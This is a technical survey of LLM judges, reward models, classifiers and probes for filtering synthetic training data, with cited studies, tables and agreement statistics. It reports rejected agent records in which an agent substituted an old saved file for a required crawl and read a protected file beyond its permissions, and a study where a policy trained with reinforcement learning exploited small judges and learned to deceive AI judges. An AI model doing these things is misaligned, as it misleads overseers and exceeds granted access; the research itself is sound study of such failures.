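Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared three judge prompts on newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite). Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The first prompt told the judge to assess the whole candidate against a short list of qualities. The second told it to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. The third told it to split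 the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covered them.

Suppose the library answer were only "You can borrow two films at a time." A judge that splits the answer into claims finds one, confirms it, and may pass the answer even though the loan period is missing. A judge that first lists what a full answer should contain is more likely to notice the omission.

The results followed this pattern on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings. Half the candidates were complete, and the rest gave only the first half of the expected answers.

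| Judge | Whole answer | Answer split into claims | Reference split into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer as a whole. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions, every prompt scored between 93% and 98.5%, so the choice of prompt made little difference.

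So newer judges seem to catch contradictions under any of these prompts, but they still need help with omissions. A lack of specificity is also an omission. The extraction task in the 2024 experiment helped in much the same way, by making the judge list what should be there. Zhang didn't use tool data, so this doesn't replicate the 2024 experiment.

The large gains on ASQA also depend on a strict definition of completeness, which the third prompt checks almost directly. When Zhang labelled 60 items by hand using a looser standard, splitting the answer worked slightly better than judging it whole, for every judge. When a model wrote the answers, the judges that split the reference marked most of the supposedly complete answers as incomplete, though nobody had verified that those answers were complete. In all the designs, the requested format put the verdict before the list of claims, and the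 opposite order might give different results.

### Separate verdicts in a current filter

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a dataset for training an AI agent to delegate parts of a task to other agents and to give each only the files and tools it needs. Each task required a "skill", a package of instructions and code for one kind of job. The model GLM-5.2 produced 4,413 records of such work and then judged them in a separate session.

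The prompt describes the judge's role in one sentence, then lists what the judge should read: the skill's documentation, the task, the protected files, the permissions granted, the record of the agent's actions and the finished product. A record must pass all four requirements. For each one, the judge returns a pass or fail and a one-sentence reason, in a format that a program can read.

| Requirement | Instruction to the judge | Records that failed |
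|---|---|---|
| Correct product | It must achieve the task's main aim with real data | 895 |
| Skill used | The agent must have run the skill's code, not just read about it | 431 |
| Natural record | Fail any record that refers to an outside plan or numbered steps | 385 |
| Access respected | Pass automatically if there was nothing protected and no delegation | 129 |

The judge passed 2,871 records, or 65%, and rejected 1,542. GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91% of the judge's overall verdicts on a sample of 100. Some records failed several requirements, so the counts per requirement add up to more than 1,542. Of the rejected records, 895 had a faulty product. The other 647 had an acceptable product but failed because of how the agent had worked, so a judge that saw only the product would probably have passed them.

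In one rejected record, an outside service refused the agent's login, and the agent submitted a report with no results. In another, the agent had to run a news crawler but summarized an old saved file instead. A third agent opened a protected settings file that only a delegated agent was supposed to read, and printed a few of its fields.

The requirement "natural" would be vague without the sign of failure the researchers attached to it. The agent had worked from a step-by-step plan, which the researchers removed from the training data and withheld from the judge. One record failed because the agent had written "The task's step 7 says". A judge that could see the plan might have accepted that phrase.

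None of the four requirements covers whether the agent granted more access than necessary, although the dataset exists to teach agents to avoid this. The plan specified the smallest set of files and tools for each delegated step, but an agent that granted more could still have passed.

### What a source text changes

A judge that is given a source text doesn't have to rely on memory, and the text can also change what counts as an error. Bashir and colleagues' German-law reviewer treats the statute as the only ground truth, so an answer that correctly cites another law still fails.

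This reviewer receives one clause and up to five question-and-answer pairs. Unlike the permission judge, it gives a single verdict for all its requirements, with a one-sentence reason. It rejected about a quarter of the pairs, but the totals don't separate rejections for invented law from those for harmless repetition. The redundancy rule rejects any pair that closely resembles another in the batch, so a reviewer that followed it literally would discard both copies.

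The rejection rate varied with the type of question.

| Type of question | Pairs written | Pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What the clause says | 12,048 | 17% |
| A client's question in everyday language | 12,194 | 26% |
| A short scenario | 7,094 | 37% |
| A scenario involving several sections | 441 | 0% |

Easy questions made up most of the rejections because they were more numerous, but scenarios failed at the highest rate among the single-clause questions. The prompt may partly explain this high rate, since under the reviewer's instructions, anything not explicitly stated counts as hallucination. For example, one clause in the civil code says only that possession passes to the heir. In a scenario, a tenant dies, an acquaintance takes valuables from the flat, and the answer explains that the heir already possessed them without having touched them. This applies the clause reasonably but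 goes beyond its explicit wording. Scenario answers may also contain more mistakes. Someone would have to read a sample of the rejected pairs to find out.

For a model that should apply the law, the requirement could allow conclusions that follow from the clause and the facts in the question. This gives the judge more to decide and probably lets more errors through.

Having the source also doesn't guarantee that the judge will rely on it. Zhang cites work by Lee and colleagues (2026) showing that judges can fail when a reference conflicts with what they learned in training. If the library lent films for 90 days, a judge might reject a correct answer because the period is unusual. A developer could test for this by changing some facts in the passages and answers to unlikely ones and checking whether the verdicts stay the same.

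### Requirements taken from a written policy

Safety training data usually has no source passage, and the standard is the developer's own policy on how a model should respond. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used such a policy to create and filter examples for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI gave a model each prompt with the written rules for that prompt's safety category, and the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that also had access to the rules then filtered the results. OpenAI removed the rules from the prompts before training, so that the new model would learn to recall them.

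Giving the judge only the relevant category keeps the prompt short and the requirements specific. But the generator and the judge use the same policy text, so if it omits some kind of harm, neither has an instruction about it.

A policy change can alter whether the same answer counts as good. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes such a change for GPT-5. The old policy on illicit behaviour depended mainly on whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but detailed instructions are not.

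"Materially easier" is still a matter of degree, so the policy lists specific things to look for, including step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting help and disclosure of sensitive data. Yuan and colleagues similarly described each level of the four-point scale they used to grade how helpful the finished models' safe answers were. A flat refusal gets 1, general safety education 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative 3, and a full answer 4. Descriptions like these give a judge specific features to look for at each level, which labels like "poor" and "excellent" do not.

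OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that human feedback can become outdated when a safety policy changes, so the developer needs new data. With an AI judge, the developer can put the new policy into the prompt and filter the same examples again. But filtering can only remove examples. If the old generator refused every question about car theft, the filtered data will still lack the overviews that the new policy allows.

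### Requirements for a single example

A general requirement such as "follows the instruction" can cover several conditions. If the instruction is to decline an invitation in three sentences without giving a reason, the judge has to check the length, the refusal and the absence of a reason. A developer can have a model turn each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some judges write their own standards. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes principles for each query and critiques the responses against them. It can repeat this several times with different principles and combine the scores by a vote.

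For the library example, a specific requirement might be "The answer gives the loan period for films as 7 days." The judge is unlikely to misapply this, but the requirement itself will be wrong if its writer misread the passage. If the generator that confused books with films also writes the checklist, the checklist may require 21 days, and the judge will reject the right answer. It seems safer to have a different model write the requirements from the passage alone, before it sees any answer.

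Scores from such checklists are also hard to compare across examples. Passing four of five easy conditions may mean less than passing two of three hard ones, so a single threshold for the whole dataset can favour instructions with easy checklists.

A judge may not follow a requirement even when it is specific. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, by reversing the criterion for each and leaving the response unchanged. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% for responses from a Llama model. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the figures suggest that the judge often based its verdict on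 something other than the stated criterion, such as a general impression of the response. Developers can run the same test on a few dozen of their own examples.

### Criteria that change during grading

Developers may not know what to require until they have read some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine practitioners as they built checks for a model that extracted up to three well-known entities from each tweet. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects a person's grades and picks the checks that best match those grades.

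Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant admitted giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers call this change in standards "criteria drift". They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

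The participants might have been right to relax the proper-noun rule, or they might have been lowering their standards to fit what the model could do. The difference matters for training data because a developer who gets used to a common fault will write a judge prompt that accepts it.

People can also agree on the wording of a requirement and mean different things by it. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got a check that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second. OpenAI found similar gaps in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had people rank four responses to each prompt by their own preferences, then compared the rankings with the written principles. Some disagreements went against a principle, but others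 arose because a sound principle was worded in a way that left room for interpretation.

A more recent study found the same trouble. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of AI judges refine scores for tasks such as screening CVs and grading essays. Most discovered their criteria gradually, by reading scored items. They also struggled to control how their feedback changed the scores. After each comment, the system rewrote the prompt and rescored every item. One participant wanted a local correction and saw all the scores change, while another expected a broad change that "ended up touching very few candidates". Partly in response, Chopra and colleagues built Attune, which compares items with one another, derives criteria and explicit scoring rules from the comparisons, and lets users edit both directly. Users can also label items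 themselves, and Attune tracks how well the scores match those labels after each change.

A developer who writes judge prompts by hand can work in a similar order. One participant in the 2024 study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. After that, the developer can draft the requirements, label a separate set of examples and rerun the judge on that set after every edit. If the requirements change, the developer needs to recheck the earlier labels, since they reflect the old standard.

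Labels can go out of date even when nobody rewrites the criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers fitted an AI judge to the first wave's scores. The raters' standards could shift between waves, so higher scores in the second wave did not necessarily mean better ideas. To correct for this, the researchers had participants rate the same control ideas in both waves and subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their second-wave ratings.

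## Scorers trained for the task

Prompting a large model to rate every example gets expensive as a dataset grows. *LittleLearner* (2026), a paper on language models that learn only elementary-school material, estimates that rating all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. The researchers instead had an AI judge rate part of the dataset and trained classifiers on those ratings. A developer who trains a scorer pays for labels and a training run, after which scoring each example usually costs very little. Trained scorers differ in what they learn from, what they output and how hard they are to change.

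### Reward models fitted to preferences

Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or model has marked one as better. The developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and trains it to give the better response the higher number.

Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it in essentially this form, where r is a response's score:

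P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a corrected library answer, with 7 days for films, and 0.5 to the original, with 21 days. The chance that a rater prefers the corrected answer is then

e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) = 82%

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose the corrected answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the original. Training therefore changes the model most when it gave the rater's choice a low probability.

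The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. Training therefore doesn't define a passing score. It also doesn't directly make scores comparable between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A good answer to a hard question could score 1.0 and a bad answer to an easy question 3.0.

Some developers keep only the examples that score above a threshold. Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, scored instruction data with a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on human feedback. They kept examples that scored above 0 in the Alpaca dataset and above 1 in a larger mixed dataset. A short definition of economics scored 6.44. An example that gave 11 as the value of 2³ + 3², which is 17, scored −3.09. Another example asked the model to assign a task to a design team, and the response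 merely stated that the team now had the task. It scored −0.006, just below the threshold of 0.

A reward model of this kind takes little compute to run because it processes the prompt and response once and generates no text. Its quality depends heavily on the base model. When Malik and colleagues trained their own, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models at mathematics. Among the training pairs, one collection helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average.

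### Models fitted to ratings on several attributes

A preference shows which response a rater liked better, but not why. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained instead on separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA collected about 10,000 human-annotated examples and replaced the last layer of its 340-billion-parameter model with one that outputs a number for each attribute. A weighted sum combines the five numbers into a single score.

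NVIDIA found that this design was better than pairwise ranking at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. After training, a developer who cares mostly about correctness can also raise its weight without collecting new labels, although adding a sixth attribute would require new ratings.

NVIDIA used a reward model to filter and rank the synthetic examples for aligning its Nemotron chat model. More than 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. The whole process needed only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them for the reward model.

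The report also shows a problem with applying one threshold to a whole dataset. NVIDIA had the same model answer synthetic prompts and real users' prompts, then scored the answers for helpfulness. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher on average, which NVIDIA attributes to those prompts being easier. A fixed threshold would therefore discard more answers to the realistic, difficult prompts. Choosing the best of several answers to each prompt avoids this.

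A scorer this large takes a lot of compute to run, even when it generates no text. In 2024 this one had the top score, 92.0%, on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. By 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had scored 93.7% on the same test.

### Small classifiers trained on a large model's ratings

A much smaller model can learn to imitate a large judge. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face made the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3-70B rated 460,000 web pages for educational value, using the added-points scheme. The developers then used a small embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers, and fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from those numbers.

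With a threshold of 3, the classifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82% on held-out pages. Llama's ratings served as the correct answers, so the score measures how well the classifier reproduced those ratings, including any mistakes in them. Scoring 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 chip-hours, or about 2.5 billion tokens per chip-hour.

Developers still use this recipe. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a paper on German training data, researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to rate 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained a small regression model for each criterion. The strictest version of their dataset contains only pages that pass all three thresholds. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the original FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages, adding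 only information about the language.

A classifier can also learn without a judge's ratings. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) uses curated texts, such as exam questions and instruction data, as good examples and random web pages as bad ones. The classifier takes 768 numbers from a multilingual embedding model, passes them through one hidden layer of 256 units, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It has about 197,000 weights, not counting the embedding model.

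The classifiers also worked on languages absent from their training data. One trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a French classifier did (rank correlation 0.88). A small model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection of pages did slightly better on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection. Turki and colleagues could not tell whether the Nordic classifier had learned something general about quality or only formatting that the curated texts share across languages.

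A classifier trained on a judge's ratings can likewise reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style raised their FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas tested. People then rated some of the texts using the original prompt's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a large Llama judge. The researchers had chosen texts whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The gap still suggests that part of the problem lies in the training labels, and a classifier that predicts those labels more accurately would not fix that part.

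These classifiers rate web pages. For synthetic examples, a small classifier seems better suited to screening out bad writing and off-topic text than to checking facts, which a stronger verifier can do afterward. An embedding compresses a whole text into a few hundred numbers, so the library answer with 21 days and the one with 7 days would probably have nearly the same embedding, and therefore nearly the same score.

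Developers with plenty of data can also make the filter very strict. The filtering pipeline in *LittleLearner* kept almost no text above elementary-school level, but it kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable texts. Rejecting around 60% of suitable texts is acceptable with a huge web dataset, but it would be a heavy loss for a developer with 10,000 expensive synthetic examples.

### Small judges that read a rubric

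Some trained scorers still take written instructions. A developer trains a small language model on many judging tasks, and users give the model a rubric that describes what each score means.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used a trained scorer to filter a dataset of more than a billion synthetic instruction-and-answer pairs. They turned about 18 million queries from real users into templates, then had a model fill them in from web documents. At least 80% of each answer was copied from the document.

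Flow Judge, an existing judge with 3.8 billion parameters, scored each query-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that scored at least 4 were kept. A score of 1 meant the answer was irrelevant, and a 5 meant it addressed the query without extraneous, vague or repetitive content.

They didn't have to collect labels or train the judge themselves. They report that it also removed badly filled templates and answers that the document didn't support. However, the rubric's levels describe relevance and concision, not factual support, so the library answer could score 5 under a literal reading. To catch such errors, a developer should make support from the passage part of the rubric and test the judge on examples with planted mistakes.

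### Probes that read internal activations

A small model's internal state, known as its activations, may contain more information about an example's quality than the model's written verdict. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from these activations without changing the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, built probes in the following steps.

1. Llama-3-8B answered questions from three mathematics and science benchmarks.
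2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.
3. A small model, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, read the same rating prompt and answer. The researchers recorded its activations at each layer without having it write a verdict.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens, or combined them in other ways, and trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek's ratings. Logistic regression on averages worked best in their comparison of methods.

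The probes typically had fewer than 100 examples for each score. Their F1 scores were about 80% to 90% when they only had to separate ratings of 4 or 5 from lower ones, but about 50% to 60% when they had to predict the exact rating. On most tasks the probes beat written verdicts from the same small models by more than 20 percentage points.

Li and colleagues then tested the probes as filters. Probes on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each answer 0 or 1 on each of the five qualities. The researchers ranked the answers by total score and trained Llama-2-7B on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. They did the same with DeepSeek's ratings and with random selections.

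The models trained on the probes' selections did about as well as those trained on DeepSeek's. Both methods generally beat random choice, though random choice sometimes matched them at medium dataset sizes. As the dataset grew, performance tended to rise, dip when weaker examples were added, then rise again. Total scores from 0 to 5 leave many ties, so a ranking in steps of 10% depends partly on how the researchers broke them.

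The experiment is encouraging for filtering with little compute, but the conditions were favourable because the same kind of model, Llama-3-8B, wrote both the answers used to fit the probes and the answers they filtered. A developer who changes the generator or the subject should recheck the probe. The small model also needs a separate prompt for each quality, so scoring five qualities takes five passes per example.

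### Accuracy and cost

A small trained scorer can be more accurate than a much larger prompted judge. The RewardBench 2 benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, mostly from real users. For most of them, the scorer must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares the best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the best general-purpose judge.

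| Task | Skywork-Reward-V2 (trained) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Spotting off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini has a large lead in mathematics, probably because it can work through a problem before choosing. The trained model leads overall, but not in every version. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 78.4, slightly below Gemini. These results date from 2025, and prompted judges have improved since.

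Trained scorers can also write out their reasoning, which takes more computation but often makes them more accurate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to compare two responses with or without reasoning. In fast mode it picks the better one immediately, and in slow mode it reasons first. A hybrid mode starts fast and reasons only when the model's probabilities indicate low confidence.

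| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Slow mode | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid mode | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

RM-Bench tests whether a scorer detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench contains hard problems with objective answers. Reasoning helped on both, and on RewardBench. The hybrid mode matched the slow mode with 22.5% fewer tokens overall, but the saving was 39% on RewardBench and only 6% on the harder JudgeBench. A developer filtering difficult examples should expect a saving closer to 6%.

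Skywork-Reward-V2, which outputs only a score, nearly matched Wu and colleagues' reasoning model. But its developers trained it on 20 million preference annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples. Reasoning may therefore reduce the need for labels, although the two models also differ in other ways.

A reward model's published ranking depends on which other models the researchers include. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two responses, decide which ones matter, and turn those into criteria. In the library example, the loan period would matter and an extra sentence of polite filler would not. The model averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, and the researchers state that it surpasses all open-source reward models. Their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, which averages about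 88% on the same two tests in Wu and colleagues' results. The prompted judges they included date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

### New requirements and unfamiliar data

A prompted judge is easiest to change. For trained scorers, the work depends on how they store their standards.

| Scorer | Output | Work per example | To change the requirements |
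|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | One number without fixed limits | One reading | Collect new pairs and retrain |
| Attribute model | One number per attribute | One reading | Change the weights, or collect ratings for a new attribute |
| Small classifier | A score or class | One reading by a very small model | Have the large model rate a new sample, then retrain |
| Small rubric judge | A score on the rubric's scale | One reading and a written verdict | Edit the rubric |
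| Probe | A class for each quality | One reading per quality | Collect a few hundred ratings and refit the probe |

A reward model can adapt to some requirements if they appear in the user's prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differed in style, such as formality or length. For each response, they wrote a prompt that made it the best choice, such as a request for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. They also reworded every prompt twice to see whether a scorer would rank the responses in the same order.

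| Scorer | Right choice between two | Best of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The small trained scorer was as accurate as a prompted model about 30 times its size, and much steadier, but both failed to pick the best of the four responses about half the time. One small model that scored responses separately was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The low accuracy for separate scores may partly reflect ties, which the test counts as errors. Models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and real users' preferences may be less tidy.

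The test covers requirements that users state. A developer's own requirement, such as that the passage must support every statement, is not part of a reward model's input unless the developer adds it to the prompt. The model may then treat it as part of the user's request or ignore it, so the developer needs to test this on labelled examples.

Trained scorers can also lose accuracy on data unlike their training examples. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The new test is harder by design, with four responses instead of two, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models generalize badly. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two tests matched less closely for existing reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

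Prompted judges can also make mistakes on unfamiliar material, but they have usually been trained on a far wider range of text and tasks than trained scorers have. It seems sensible to use a prompted judge while the requirements and the generator are still changing, and to train a scorer once they have settled and the number of examples justifies it.

### Selecting examples and optimizing against a judge

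A judge that works well as a filter can work badly in reinforcement learning. A filter scores a fixed set of examples. In each round of reinforcement learning, a model writes new answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of judges as training signals. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and were trained on the large judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

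The researchers then used each small judge to train three other models with reinforcement learning, for up to 1,200 steps. The large judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rose while the large judge's fell, the model had learned to exploit the small judge, a problem called reward hacking.

The table gives each small judge's agreement with the large one as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

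| Small judge | Agreement | Large judge's view of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen 4B, reasoning learned from the large judge | 0.86 | High scores |
| Qwen 8B, reasoning learned from the large judge | 0.89 | High scores |

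Agreement with the large judge on a fixed test set did not predict which judges models would learn to exploit. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed best, yet models still learned to exploit it. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it.

The high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that a model trained with a reasoning judge had learned to deceive AI judges, including the large one, instead of giving better answers. The study shows that reasoning judges transfer the large judge's preferences more fully, and that models can exploit those preferences.

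Reasoning also required a lot of computation. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict. A version that wrote about 43 tokens agreed less with the large judge (0.80) and led to worse reward hacking. In the main experiments, the researchers used 32 A100 chips to train each model and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Judges that compared answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as those that scored each answer separately.

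Filtering a dataset once exploits a judge's flaws much less than reinforcement learning does. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers and 10 contain an odd phrase that makes the judge give full marks. If the developer keeps the best 5,000, those 10 make up at most 0.2% of the training set. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward each time it uses the phrase, so the phrase can spread to almost every answer.

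Malik and colleagues' results fit this difference. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to benchmark questions. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. When the researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the scores predicted the results much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some high-scoring ones helped little because they came from a different base model than the model being trained.

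Selecting examples by a judge's scores is safer than optimizing a model against those scores, but only up to a point. A developer who generates thousands of answers per prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring one is more likely to pick an answer that scored well because of a rare judging error. Repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining also come closer to optimization. Changing the judge between rounds may help if the new judge doesn't share the old one's errors.

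## How far AI verifiers agree with human raters

Many of the trained scorers in the last section learned to reproduce a larger model's ratings, so their test results show little about whether those ratings were right. To check this, developers have people label a sample of examples and count how often the verifier's verdicts match the human labels.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of examples on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a person labels 100 synthetic examples and finds 10 bad ones. A judge also flags 10, but the person marked only 5 of those as bad.

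| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: good | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Person: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The AI judge and the human raters agree on 90 of 100 examples, although the judge misses half the bad ones. A judge that passed every example would also reach 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, meaning the agreement two raters would reach if each kept the same rate of flagging but flagged at random. Here both pass 90% of the examples and flag 10%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

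kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If half the examples were bad and the judge flagged half, chance agreement would be 50%, and 90% agreement with human raters would give a kappa of 0.80. A judge that passes every example gets a kappa of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". The gap is 0.46 in the first case, where kappa is 0.44, and 0.10 when half the examples are bad.

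In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to check solutions to scientific computing tasks. They compared the verdicts with those of programs that doctoral students had written for 50 of the tasks. Programs that the model wrote in one step rejected every solution, but still agreed with the students' programs on 86.1% of 424 solutions because the students' programs rejected that share. Programs that it wrote from a detailed plan agreed on 87.5%. The published rates imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0 for the first method and about 0.52 for the second. The programs written from a plan accepted about 72 solutions, of which only about 39 passed the students' checks.

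Kappa depends on how common bad examples are, so kappas from datasets with very different shares of bad examples are hard to compare. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of bad examples and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones agrees with the human rater 90% of the time whatever the mix, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the examples are bad, 0.59 when a tenth are, and 0.24 when one in fifty is.

Researchers have proposed several replacements. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of good examples accepted and the share of bad examples caught. This average is 72% for the judge in the table and does not change with the mix of good and bad examples. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its lopsided samples and reports percentage agreement and two adjusted measures. One of them, PABAK, is twice the percentage agreement minus one when there are two labels,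 so a judge that passed everything in the table would score 0.80. The four counts in the table are more useful than any of these measures, because readers can calculate all the measures from them.

Papers often describe kappa values with a scale from 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The cut-offs are conventions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

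### Human checks of generated data

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) generated about 340,000 medical questions and answers to train clinical models. One clinician audited 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected 10. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, checked the same items for specific faults. The table shows how many of the clinician's findings each judge also reported. The percentages are calculated from the published kappas.

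| Fault | Gemini: found | Gemini: agreement, kappa | Gemma: found | Gemma: agreement, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 3 of 6 | 80%, 0.23 | 3 of 6 | 83%, 0.29 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 2 of 4 | 93%, 0.46 | 2 of 4 | 90%, 0.35 |
| Ambiguous question | 5 of 10 | 88%, 0.52 | 3 of 10 | 88%, 0.42 |
| Hallucination | 1 of 4 | 90%, 0.20 | 1 of 4 | 83%, 0.09 |

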